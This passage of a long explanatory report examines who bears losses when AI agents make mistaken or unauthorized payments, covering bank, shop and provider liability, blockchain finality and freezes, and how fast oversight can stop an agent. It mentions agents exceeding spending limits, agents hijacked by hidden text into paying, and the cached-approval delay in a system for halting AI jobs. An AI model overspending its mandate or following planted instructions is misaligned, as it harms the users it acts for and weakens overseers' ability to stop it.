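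Citibank sued within days. *Discharging the Discharge for Value Defense*, a law paper on the case, reports that many observers expected Citibank to win. New York law generally requires people to return mistaken payments unless they have relied on the money so heavily that repayment would be unjust. But in February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman applied the discharge-for-value exception, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment that settles a genuine debt. The exception applies only if the creditor did not trick the payer and had no notice of the mistake. Revlon did owe the money, and each lender had received exactly what it was owed in principal and interest. Furman found that the lenders had no notice of the mistake when the money arrived.

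In September 2022, the appeal court reversed the decision for two reasons, either of which was enough. First, the lenders had ignored what Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *No 500m Windfall for Lenders in Mistaken Wire Transfer Case* (2022) calls "visible red flags". Revlon seemed unable to repay, and nobody had sent the advance notice that the loan agreement required for early repayment. A prudent investor would have called Citibank and learned of the mistake at once. None of the ten managers did, although an employee at one of them had asked colleagues whether the payment might be a mistake.

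Second, the loan was not due for another three years, so the lenders had no right to the money yet. In *Banque Worms*, the 1991 case behind the exception, a borrower told its bank to repay a loan that was already due, then changed its mind. The bank sent almost $2 million anyway by mistake, and the lender could keep it. Judge Park (2022) agreed with the result in Citibank's case in a separate opinion, which described the exception as a narrow one to the ordinary duty to return mistaken payments.

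Suppose a manufacturer's agent orders payment of an overdue $20,000 invoice. The manufacturer needs the cash for wages and cancels the order in time, but the bank pays anyway. The supplier can probably keep the money, as in *Banque Worms*, because the manufacturer owed it. The bank may be liable for ignoring the cancellation.

Citibank went without about $500 million for more than two years. It had a realistic chance of recovering the money only because the trial court quickly barred the lenders from moving it. Revlon filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, before the appeal was decided. If Citibank had lost, its best hope might have been to take over the lenders' claims against Revlon, which were worth $100 million to $150 million at August 2020 market prices.

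A company could not sensibly spend two years in court over a $20,000 claim. It might not know who controlled the receiving account, and a payee could move the money long before a judge froze it. Citibank would have avoided its entire loss by filling in two more fields, though no procedure catches every error. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) lists five other mistaken wires reported since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars. The firm found them while researching a brief that urged the appeal court not to put finality ahead of fairness.

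### When the agent spends £202 instead of £200

Citibank's staff did not know what they were sending. An agent may exceed its instructions without making that kind of mistake, as in the June roundtable's example of a £202 purchase under a £200 limit.

After such a purchase, the user may have a dispute with the shop over the contract, with the bank over the payment, and with the agent's provider over the service. The user can win one and lose another. For example, a bank might have to refund an unauthorized payment even though the user still owes the shop for the goods.

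The result depends largely on who could see the limit:

| Where the user recorded the £200 limit | Against the shop | Against a UK bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only in a chat with the agent | The user probably has to pay | The payment probably counts as authorized |
| In a signed mandate that the shop received | The user has a good argument that there is no contract | Depends on whether the mandate was also part of the bank's procedure |
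| In a spending limit at the bank | The user probably has to pay | The user has a strong claim to a refund |

These are likely outcomes under general principles, but courts have had little chance to test them. Clifford Chance reports that roundtable participants expected lawsuits soon, including some over agents that ran up large bills while legitimately pursuing the user's request. Those cases are harder than a dispute over an extra £2.

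### The contract with the shop

US law already covered contracts made by software before agents used language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, is in force in every state except New York, which has its own statute. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to one without review by an individual. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about their actions or reviewed the terms, so a user can't get out of a purchase just because no person saw the price.

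The official comments to UETA describe such a program as a tool, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. They add that if programs come to learn from experience and change their own instructions, courts may interpret the definition accordingly. This leaves room for argument about agents built on language models, but the comment dates from 1999 and gives courts no test to apply.

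Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose someone orders 11 pairs of shoes instead of one from an automated shop that gives no chance to correct the order. The buyer can undo the order by promptly telling the shop, following its reasonable instructions for returning the shoes, and not using or benefiting from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms of sale.

But the right protects an individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. In the £202 purchase, the user's own agent made the mistake, and it may have been dealing with another program. The user would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely helps a buyer who paid more than intended. Section 10 could apply if the shop had supplied the agent and the user had typed in the wrong limit.

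Courts can also borrow from the ordinary law of agency, although software is not a legal agent. A business is usually bound by an employee who appears to have authority, even if it has privately told the employee not to spend more than £200. But a shop that has seen the limit cannot rely on the employee's apparent authority to exceed it. Similarly, a shop that accepts £202 when the user's signed mandate sets a maximum of £200 is taking a risk it could have avoided.

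The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed unexpected behaviour more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. The model law attributes an action carried out by an automated system to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. A further article prevents the other party from relying on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

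Under that article, an agent's order for 1,000 pairs of sneakers for one household might not bind the user, because the shop should have realized that something was wrong. But a price of £202 would look normal to a shop that had not seen the limit. Like the dissent in *Quoine v B2C2*, the test depends on what a reasonable counterparty would have noticed. The article has legal force only in countries that enact it.

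### The claim against the bank

If a payment counts as unauthorized, the payer's bank generally has to refund it, even if no one can find the payee. Users therefore have a strong reason to say that they authorized the agent but not a particular purchase.

In the US, that argument usually fails for payments from a consumer's bank account. Regulation E defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a means of access, such as a card and code, until the consumer tells the bank that person's transfers are no longer authorized. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given. Goodwin concludes that the same applies to an AI agent.

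Someone who gives an agent their bank login and a $200 spending limit is probably liable for a $202 purchase, and also for a $2,000 one. Even after telling the agent to stop, the user remains responsible for later transfers until they tell the bank that the agent is no longer authorized.

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, which does not obviously include software. A court might decide that the agent's provider started the transfer, or that the agent was a tool and the consumer started it. The consumer would usually bear the loss under either reading.

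Payments by hijacked agents are harder to classify. US regulators treat a transfer as unauthorized if a thief tricks a consumer into revealing a password and uses it to send money, but the transfer is authorized if the thief persuades the consumer to send the money. When hidden text causes an agent to pay, the thief never has the password and the consumer never decides to pay. The consumer could argue that the thief started the transfer, but the bank could reply that the consumer chose to give the agent access.

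The test for credit cards, under Regulation Z, is slightly different and depends on whether whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its limit. A bank can generally hold a company to a payment order the company did not authorize if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

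Under EU and UK law, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must show that it authenticated the payment, and its record that someone used the customer's credentials does not necessarily prove consent.

Suppose a user and a UK bank have agreed that the user consents to payments by signing a mandate, and the bank processes £202 under a mandate limited to £200. The user did not consent to that payment, so the bank should refund the full £202, generally by the end of the next business day. The user would then owe the shop for the product if the contract was valid, or would otherwise have to return it. If instead the bank did not know about the limit and the user's agent followed the agreed procedure, the bank can argue that the user consented to whatever the agent chose.

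In the EU and the UK, card payers can also ask for a refund within eight weeks if their authorization did not specify an exact amount and the final charge is more than they could reasonably have expected. An extra £2 is unlikely to qualify, but a £900 hotel bill might if the user had asked the agent for a cheap one.

The agent's provider may also have to help cover the loss. Roundtable participants noted that choosing a product is not usually a regulated activity, but starting a payment is. They thought the agent's operator would need to be, or work through, a regulated payment initiation service, which starts payments from a customer's bank account. For an unauthorized payment, the bank refunds the customer first and can then claim the money from the initiation service if that service was responsible. This spares the customer from having to work out which company's system failed.

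### The claim against the agent's provider

The user may have a better moral case against the company that supplied the agent than against the bank or the shop. Goodwin regards disputes between users and these suppliers as the main area of legal uncertainty in the US. Existing statutes barely address them, so courts would have to look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records survive.

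In the guide's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the user's stated limits but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and check the bags in again. The user never mentioned a minimum connection time, but most people would assume that a ticket had to be usable.

Even a user who wins a claim may recover little. If the user set a £200 limit and the agent paid £202 for a product worth £202, the loss from exceeding the limit is arguably only £2. The provider's terms may also exclude or cap its liability, subject to consumer law. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, which examines AI in UK retail finance, found that around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few know that formal routes to compensation won't apply.

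### Does existing law suffice?

Supporters of existing law argue that people have always used intermediaries who sometimes exceed their instructions. According to Clifford Chance, some roundtable participants objected to treating AI as very different from other software and thought the question of an agent's identity was a distraction. They saw little difficulty in holding a large shop responsible for an agent it provides to help customers buy things. For consumers with clearly defined mandates, they thought regulators needed only to apply existing payment rules to a new form of authorization.

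Goodwin similarly finds the division of risk between US customers and their banks clear enough. But a clear rule can still put most of the loss on the person least able to predict the agent's behaviour. Under Regulation E, for example, a consumer can lose $2,000 through an agent told to spend $200.

AI agents also differ from human intermediaries when something goes wrong. An employee who exceeds their authority can lose their job, and in some cases the other party can sue them, but an AI agent has no assets and cannot be sued. Some participants therefore thought lawmakers needed to decide who is responsible when an agent acts unexpectedly.

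In *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, the law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and a clear division of liability for errors, hallucinations and fraud. It notes that the UK's current authentication rules assume a human starts each payment. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says that whoever is responsible for an agent's payments needs enough control over the system, and that this need conflicts with the agent's autonomy. Breeden named consent, disputes and liability among the biggest open issues in agent payments and said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

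Contract law probably gives a workable answer to whether the user has to pay the shop. The case for new rules is stronger for the payment itself. If the user accepted a price of £200 and the agent paid £202, the law has to classify the whole £202 as either authorized or unauthorized. A new rule could require banks and providers to record a spending limit, and make whichever of them ignored it pay the excess. That would suit a £2 overspend better than a complete refund, although it would not help the passenger with the one-hour connection.

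Participants worried that regulators could enforce such a rule only against regulated financial firms, so banks might end up paying for AI developers' mistakes. One suggestion was to require insurance or a deposit for higher-value transactions. Insurance would give the user a solvent party to claim from, but insurers have little history from which to estimate how often agents make expensive mistakes.

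### Card rules and UK reform at the end of 2026

Card networks have moved faster than lawmakers. Goodwin reports that Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance on agent purchases. Visa requires companies that let users buy through agents to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep detailed records. A company that complies will probably avoid network penalties, but its users can still sue it for exceeding their instructions. The records could help either side, since they might show that the user set a £200 limit or that the user later approved £202.

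In the UK, HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorized payments need to change for agents. It acknowledges that the current regulations predate AI agents and may not fully support them, but doesn't propose a specific division of losses. The government had already committed to revoking the detailed authentication rules so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. The payment company GoCardless summarizes a separate government plan in *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026), which says the resulting "trust framework" should cover legal liability and ways to identify agents.

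The consultation closed on 6 October. Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!* (2026) reports that the Treasury hoped to respond before the end of the year and apparently wants the new system in force by the end of 2028, though the date could slip. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026) notes that the EU is putting its detailed requirements into legislation, while the UK would move many of its own into the FCA's rulebook. The FCA could correct a rule on agents without waiting for Parliament or ministers, but companies would be less certain that the rule would last.

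Until then, UK regulators are applying existing law. In the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators jointly explain how current rules apply to personal AI agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) summarizes their position: businesses remain responsible for what their agents do. The law firm also cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

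*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that in November the FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all, and what liabilities would follow if they did. A bank that expects to refund every disputed agent purchase may decide to block agents. The agents' owners could then give them stablecoin wallets, which let the agents pay freely but leave no bank or card issuer to refund the payment.

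## Can a blockchain transaction be stopped or undone?

Even when an agent pays from its own stablecoin wallet, others may still be able to intervene, such as the company that issued the token, the developers of a contract, or the operators of the computers that maintain the ledger. They have mostly intervened against thieves who took millions of dollars, so the owner of an agent that paid the wrong supplier $20,000 can't count on their help.

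### From signature to finality

Suppose the manufacturer's agent sends $20,000 of the stablecoin USDC to a supplier directly on Ethereum. It signs a transaction that specifies the token, the recipient, the amount and the highest network fee it will pay. Until the signed transaction leaves the agent's computer, the owner can cancel the payment by deleting every copy of the transaction.

The agent then sends the transaction to the network, where it waits in a public queue. Every 12 seconds, the network selects one of its validators, the computers that maintain the ledger, to add a block of transactions. Transactions that offer higher fees mostly go first, so a payment with a competitive fee usually waits less than a minute.

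Once a validator includes the transaction in a block, USDC's program moves $20,000 from the manufacturer's balance to the supplier's. Other validators vote on the block, and it normally becomes final about 13 to 15 minutes later. Replacing a final block would require validators with at least a third of all deposited ether to vote for two conflicting versions of the ledger, and the network would destroy their deposits. Validators have deposited more than 30 million ether, so at the April 2026 price of about $2,300 per ether, the penalty would exceed $23 billion.

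### Replacing a waiting transaction

The owner's last chance to withdraw the payment is while it waits in the queue. Each Ethereum account numbers its transactions, and the ledger accepts only one per number. If the agent's payment is number 57, the owner can sign another transaction numbered 57 that sends zero ether to the owner's own address and offers a higher fee. Most of the network's computers accept a replacement only if its fee is at least 10% higher. If a validator includes the replacement in a block, the original payment can never go through.

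Cancelling a pending transaction often fails because the owner has only seconds to act. The owner also needs the account's key. If the agent is still running and detects that its payment, say number 57, has disappeared, it may send the payment again as number 58. Cancelling one transaction can also make later ones go through sooner, because the network processes an account's transactions in order. If the agent has queued numbers 57 to 60, cancelling only 57 lets the other three proceed.

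Many agents also avoid the public queue. Algithami describes how traders watch it for profitable opportunities. If an agent offers to buy a token at up to 3% above the market price, a trader's program can buy first, let the agent's purchase push up the price, and then sell at a profit. To prevent this, the agent can send its transaction privately to a company that assembles blocks. That hides the trade from other traders, but the company may put it in a block before the owner's replacement transaction arrives.

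The owner can't stop a typical x402 payment by replacing the transaction, because the facilitator submits it from its own account. The owner has to use the token's separate cancellation message instead.

### All or nothing

A single Ethereum transaction can include several steps. For example, an agent might borrow $1 million, buy tokens on one exchange, sell them on another for $1,004,000, and repay the loan. If the sale brings in only $990,000, the agent can't repay the loan, so the network undoes every step and the agent loses only the network fee.

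This property is called atomic execution. Each validator runs the whole transaction without a break, so nobody can stop it between the purchase and the sale. This prevents the half-finished state that results when a company stops an agent midway through buying a machine. But any condition for stopping must be in the transaction before it runs, such as an instruction to undo everything if the agent would end up with less than $1 million.

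Atomic execution covers only what happens on one blockchain. If the transaction pays for a machine, the network can't undo the supplier's delivery. Algithami notes that linking several contracts in this way can amplify a failure, because the combined result becomes irreversible once the network commits it.

### How long finality takes

| Blockchain | Time between blocks | When recipients usually treat a payment as final |
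| --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin | About 10 minutes | After six blocks, or about an hour |
| Ethereum | 12 seconds | After about 13 to 15 minutes |
| Avalanche | A second or two | Within about two seconds |

A Bitcoin payment never becomes completely final. Computers called miners compete to add blocks of transactions to the ledger, and the network follows the version with the most computing work behind it. An attacker could secretly build a version that omits a payment and publish it once it has more work behind it than the public one. Each block added after the payment makes this less likely.

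If the attacker controls a share *q* of the computing power and is *z* blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is:

**(q ÷ (1 − q))^z**

For an attacker with 10% of the computing power, the fraction is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth. The attacker's chance of catching up is 11% from one block behind, 0.14% from three, and about 1 in 531,000 from six. Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, also allowed for blocks the attacker might build while the recipient waits, which raises the risk after six blocks to about 1 in 4,100. For an attacker with 30% of the power, that risk is about 13%.

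Smaller networks are easier to overtake. In September 2025, miners working with the Qubic project replaced 18 blocks of the privacy-focused currency Monero, removing about 118 transactions from the ledger. Such replacements put recipients at risk of losing a payment, but they give an agent's owner no practical way to reverse a payment they regret.

Most x402 payments take place on Base, a network that processes transactions itself and records them on Ethereum. Coinbase, the company behind Base, runs the computer that puts transactions in order and confirms a payment within about two seconds. The payment becomes as secure as one on Ethereum only when Ethereum finalizes the record, and until then the recipient relies on Coinbase to honor its confirmation. None of these times determines when a payment is legally final, which the EU's proposed regulation would address only for the systems it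 covers.

### Pausing a contract

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. Its developers can include a pause function, which lets chosen people block deposits, trades or withdrawals. A pause affects only later transactions, so it can protect money still in the contract but can't recover money that has already left.

Balancer, a trading service that holds tokens in shared pools, paused its newer pools during a theft of about $128 million on 3 November 2025. Many older pools remained exposed because they could no longer be paused. Balancer had given their pause function an expiry date so that nobody could lock up users' money indefinitely.

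Pauses also affect people who did nothing wrong. For example, a borrower may be unable to repay a loan or add collateral while prices fall. EtherWorld's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reported emergency pauses at several major services after the April 2026 theft of $292 million from Kelp DAO, which issues tokens backed by deposited ether.

### Delaying withdrawals

A contract can also delay every large withdrawal to give people or programs time to object. The Rainbow Bridge, which moves tokens between Ethereum and the NEAR blockchain, uses such a delay. In August 2022, an attacker submitted a false record that could have led to a theft. The attacker chose a Saturday morning, apparently hoping that staff would be slow to respond, but an automated monitor challenged the record within 31 seconds. Users lost nothing, and the attacker forfeited a deposit of 5 ether, worth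 about $8,000.

Beanstalk, a stablecoin project that let its token holders vote on changes, required a one-day delay after a proposal was published, but nobody used that time to stop an attack in April 2022. The attacker published a proposal that would transfer the project's funds, then waited the required day. In a single atomic transaction, which nobody could interrupt once it began, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to win the vote, took the funds and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

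Such a delay would work like an overnight bank hold for an agent's owner. It suits a company's savings better than the small balance an agent uses to buy data.

### Freezing a stablecoin

Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens after they have changed hands. The token's program keeps a list of blocked addresses, and the issuer adds the suspect's address. The tokens stay at that address, but any attempt to transfer them fails. Some issuers can also destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim.

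The largest recent test of freezing stolen funds followed a theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. CoinGape's *CLARITY Act Freeze Tools Could Have Limited $6.3B Binance Losses* (2026) reports that attackers took about $6.3 billion in under four hours. Tether froze roughly $1.57 billion of its stablecoin, Circle blocked more than $800 million of USDC, and Ripple froze $200 million of its own token. Binance said about $3 billion was frozen in total, with help from other partners.

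A freeze works only if it takes effect before the money leaves the address. AMLBot, a blockchain analysis firm, reported in 2025 that suspects had moved about $78 million of Tether's stablecoin while freezes were pending. One of Tether's authorized signers would submit a freeze request, and others then had to confirm it. In one case this took 44 minutes, during which anyone watching the blockchain could see that a freeze was coming.

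Ether and bitcoin have no issuer that can freeze them. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion of ether and related tokens from the exchange Bybit. In the first days, exchanges and issuers froze only about $43 million, or 3%.

Issuers are also unlikely to freeze funds that an agent sent by mistake. They generally act on official orders or strong evidence of crime, and a supplier commits no crime by receiving a duplicate payment. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposal from two US Treasury agencies, notes that many issuers deal directly with only a small number of larger companies. The agent's owner may therefore not be a customer of the issuer.

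### When validators intervene

Validators can refuse to process a thief's transactions. On 22 May 2025, attackers took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui needs approval from validators with at least two-thirds of the network's stake, so those with just over a third can block a transaction. Validators refused to process transfers from the attackers' accounts, which trapped $162 million. The attackers had already moved about $60 million to Ethereum. A week later, a vote with 90.9% support approved a software change that moved the trapped tokens without the attackers' keys.

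Refusal is much less effective on Ethereum, because any validator can include a transaction when its turn comes to produce a block. If validators that produce 90% of blocks refused to include a thief's transfer, the thief would wait only about two minutes on average for another validator to include it.

Some networks instead give emergency powers to a small group. After the Kelp DAO theft, some of the stolen ether was on Arbitrum, a network that records its transactions on Ethereum. Nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council can approve an emergency change. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that the council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71.1 million, to a frozen wallet. Only a further decision through Arbitrum's governance process could release it. According to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to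 KelpDAO Exploit*, the council acted on information from law enforcement about the thief's identity and said the move affected no other users.

| Theft | Amount taken | Amount frozen | Share | Who intervened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.46bn | About $43m in the first days | 3% | Exchanges and token issuers |
| Cetus, May 2025 | $223m | $162m | 73% | Sui's validators |
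| Kelp DAO, April 2026 | $292m | $71.1m | 24% | Arbitrum's Security Council |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3bn | About $3bn | 48% | Token issuers and other partners |

Frozen money has not necessarily been returned to its owner, so these shares overstate what victims had recovered at that point. They also come from large thefts that attracted immediate attention, whereas a security council would not convene over a $20,000 invoice.

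Validators can also stop the entire network. Berachain's validators did so after the Balancer theft spread to their blockchain, and the operator of a trading program later returned about $12.8 million. But a halt blocks every other user's payments too, including other owners' attempts to withdraw money from a faulty agent's wallet.

### Changing the ledger: the DAO

A network's most drastic remedy is to change the ledger. Ethereum did this in 2016 after an attack on the DAO, an investment fund that operated through a smart contract. On 17 June, an attacker exploited a flaw in the contract to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, to a new fund. The contract's rules prevented withdrawals from new funds for about four weeks.

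Developers first proposed that the network refuse the attacker's transactions, but researchers found that this would let other attackers overload the network. On 20 July, most participants adopted new software that moved about 12 million ether from the DAO and its offshoots to a contract where investors could claim refunds. The change left everyone else's transactions in place. Some participants objected to any change and kept running the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the money.

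After the Bybit theft, some people called for Ethereum to do the same. But the DAO's ether had been locked in one place for weeks, while Bybit's thieves could move the stolen ether at once. By 2025, Ethereum also supported thousands of connected services, so taking back ether that had changed hands could have harmed many people who had received it honestly.

In December 2025, an attacker took about $3.9 million from Flow, a smaller blockchain. Validators halted the network, and Flow's developers planned to restore an earlier version of the ledger, which would have erased several hours of transactions. The operator of a service that moves tokens between blockchains objected because a user who had moved tokens from Flow to Ethereum during those hours would have ended up with them on both. The developers abandoned the plan and removed the attacker's tokens individually.

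### The argument over emergency powers

Supporters of emergency powers can point to the $162 million frozen on Sui, which the thieves would probably have kept without intervention. The main objection is that whoever holds these powers might also block honest users, under pressure or by mistake.

A court can compel whoever controls a blockchain service to act. In February 2023, the High Court in London ordered Oasis, which ran a website for managing crypto loans, to help retrieve assets linked to an earlier theft. Oasis used its administrative access to move about $225 million out of the suspected thief's account. Its users had not expected the company to be able to take assets out of their accounts, and a criminal who stole the same access could have done so too.

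Controllers also make mistakes. In October 2025, Paxos, which issues a stablecoin for PayPal, accidentally created $300 trillion of it. Paxos fixed the error by destroying the excess about 20 minutes later, but a similar mistake with a freeze could lock thousands of wallets.

The risk is greater when many agents depend on one issuer. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites research by the trading firm Keyrock in which 98.6% of payments attributed to AI agents used USDC. Circle, which issues USDC, can block individual addresses or pause all USDC transfers on a blockchain. A mistaken pause could stop nearly all of these agents' payments at once.

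A token issuer can be sued for freezing tokens, and a theft victim might sue it for waiting too long to freeze them. Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company, sued Tether in 2025, alleging that Tether had frozen about $44.7 million of Riverstone's tokens at the request of Bulgarian police without following the proper legal procedure. The Blockchain Association, an industry group, has asked US regulators to protect issuers from liability when they freeze tokens temporarily in good faith.

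Senator Cynthia Lummis argued after the Binance theft that the proposed CLARITY Act would have given companies this kind of protection. According to CoinGape, Amanda Fischer of the campaign group Better Markets replied that asset freezes require court orders. The bill had failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September. Legal 500's *Blockchain And Digital Assets News And Trends* (2026) explains that unfinished bills will generally have to start again when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

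A temporary freeze is easier to justify than a power to move someone's tokens, because the controller can lift a mistaken freeze but may be unable to recover tokens it sent to the wrong person. A mistaken freeze can still make the owner miss a payment or a chance to sell. Requiring several people to agree, as Arbitrum does, reduces the risk from a mistake or a stolen key, but it also gives a thief more time to act.

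### The US duty to freeze stablecoins

Under the *GENIUS Act* (2025), the main US law on stablecoins, a company may issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technology to comply with any "lawful order" and will comply. Such an order can require the company to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, or to prevent their transfer.

The Act requires these orders to be final and valid, issued under federal law by a court or authorized federal agency, and open to review or appeal. They must also identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity". An order to freeze "all tokens used by faulty AI agents" would probably be too vague, while one that lists 40 wallet addresses could qualify.

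Foreign issuers face a similar condition. Exchanges and other service providers may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin in the US unless that company can and will obey lawful orders. The Act doesn't give an agent's owner a right to demand a freeze, so the owner would have to persuade a court or government agency to order one.

The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, issued its main rule in October 2026 but left sanctions and money laundering to separate rules, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) still listed those rules as proposals on 5 November.

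FinCEN and OFAC had proposed the rules in April. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that issuers would have to be able to block and freeze transfers between users, even when the issuer is not a party. Otherwise, the rule would miss most illegal activity, because issuers have few direct customers. Issuers would not have to monitor every transfer for suspicious activity. But an issuer that failed to maintain a proper sanctions program could face penalties of up to $100,000 a day, and up to another $100,000 a day if it did so knowingly.

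The Blockchain Association objects to treating a token's automatic program as evidence that the issuer controls each transfer. This argument is reasonable for detecting suspicious payments, since an issuer such as Circle doesn't choose whom an agent pays, but it is weaker for freezing a known address, which the issuer can do.

### The EU rule on stopping smart contracts

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act requires some smart contracts to have a way to stop or interrupt their operation, in particular to prevent further accidental execution. The requirement has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers only contracts that carry out an agreement to make data available, not blockchain programs in general.

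For example, a company might sell readings from its factory machines through a contract that automatically gives paying customers access. The business that supplies the contract must make sure someone can stop it. The article also requires controls on who can stop it and a way to preserve the contract's records afterwards. It doesn't require anyone to reverse earlier payments.

An ordinary stablecoin transfer or token trade is outside this scope. Article 36 probably doesn't apply even when an agent buys a data file through x402, because the stablecoin's program only moves money. It would be much more likely to apply to a contract that both collected payment and controlled access to the data.

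Even this narrow duty may not last. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU would both have to agree.

### Tokenized shares at the US depository

The Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds more than $100 trillion of securities for banks and brokers, built its blockchain service with the power to reverse transfers. Its parent company, DTCC (2026), processed the first live trades on 15 July 2026 and announced in late October that the service had launched.

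The SEC's *No-Action Letter Request Related to The Depository Trust Company's Development* (2025) describes a design in which a bank or broker asks DTC to replace its ordinary account entry for some shares with tokens on an approved blockchain. The bank or broker can then send the tokens to another participant at any hour without instructing DTC. The tokens can move only to wallets that participants have registered, and DTC's software tracks every transfer to keep the official record.

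DTC also has a "root wallet" on each blockchain. Its keys let DTC transfer, destroy or reissue any of the tokens without the holder's key. DTC may use this power to correct mistaken entries, replace lost tokens or respond to wrongdoing.

Suppose a broker's agent sends 1,000 tokenized shares to the wrong bank at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The transfer may be final on the blockchain within seconds, but the broker can still report the mistake to DTC, which can identify the bank that received the tokens and move them back. A fund that trades through the broker would have to ask the broker to report the mistake, because DTC recognizes only its own participants as holders.

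The case for reversal is harder to make if the receiving bank has already sold the tokens to someone who didn't know about the mistake. US commercial law generally protects such a buyer, so DTC's technical ability to take the tokens back doesn't determine who should have them. An agent that sold the wrong shares at the right price would also have a weak case, because the transfer went where the agent intended and the buyer paid for it.

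DTC controls only the securities side of a sale. If the agent sold the 1,000 shares for $50,000 of stablecoins, the payment would happen outside DTC. Reversing only the share transfer would leave the buyer without the shares or the money, so a full reversal would need the seller to cooperate or the stablecoin's issuer to act separately.

The SEC's staff agreed not to recommend enforcement against the service under certain rules for three years from its launch. In return, DTC must report every use of the root wallet to the staff each quarter. DTC also gives the tokens no collateral value in its own risk management, so it doesn't rely on them if a participant fails.

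## What would effective oversight of autonomous execution require?

Few owners of automated agents can get a mistaken transfer moved back as easily as a broker that reports one to DTC. For most, oversight has to stop the transfer before it becomes final, and a fast payment system leaves only seconds to do that.

### When stopping takes longer than finality

Suppose a faulty agent sends 20 payments of $500 per second, and each payment becomes final after 10 seconds. The owner's stop takes effect 35 seconds after the first bad payment. By then the agent has sent 700 payments. The 500 from the first 25 seconds, worth $250,000, are final, and the last 200, worth $100,000, are still pending.

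If stopping takes longer than finality, the amount that is already final when the stop takes effect is:

**final amount = payment rate × (time to stop − time to finality)**

| Time to stop | Already final | Still pending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | $0 | $50,000 |
| 10 seconds | $0, with the first payment about to become final | $100,000 |
| 35 seconds | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 minutes | $2.9 million | $100,000 |

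The pending $100,000 is safe only if the owner can still withdraw it. With a euro instant payment, the payer normally loses that right when the bank receives the order, so the owner could not withdraw any of the $350,000. Even where the owner can withdraw, the oldest pending payment becomes final a twentieth of a second after the stop. The stop has to trigger the withdrawals automatically, because staff won't have time to send them.

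A faster stop reduces the loss but can't guarantee a maximum, since nobody knows in advance how long it will take to notice a fault. A limit on total payments can guarantee one. If the bank refuses the agent's payments once they total $50,000, and only a person can reset the total, the agent reaches the limit in five seconds and the owner loses at most $50,000, whether staff respond in 35 seconds or after the weekend. A limit of $50,000 an hour is much weaker, because an agent that fails at 6 p.m. on Friday could send $3.1 million by 8 a.m. on Monday.

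Limits on total payments work badly when an agent normally pays out money as fast as it would during a fault. If the agent normally pays out $10,000 a second, a $50,000 limit would interrupt it every five seconds. The owner could instead restrict the recipients or use a slower payment method. If the owner could withdraw each payment within an hour, all 700 would still be recoverable after 35 seconds, but the owner has to choose that delay in advance, like the limit.

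### A 35-second stop in practice

The 35 seconds in the example include noticing the fault and deciding to act. One of the few published figures for stopping an AI system covers only the time after that decision. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how Control Room stops a job. Each job has an identification number, which it sends to the software that runs the model whenever it needs output. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and after a stop order the answer is no. To handle the volume of requests, the system stores recent answers, so an old "yes" can stay in use for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

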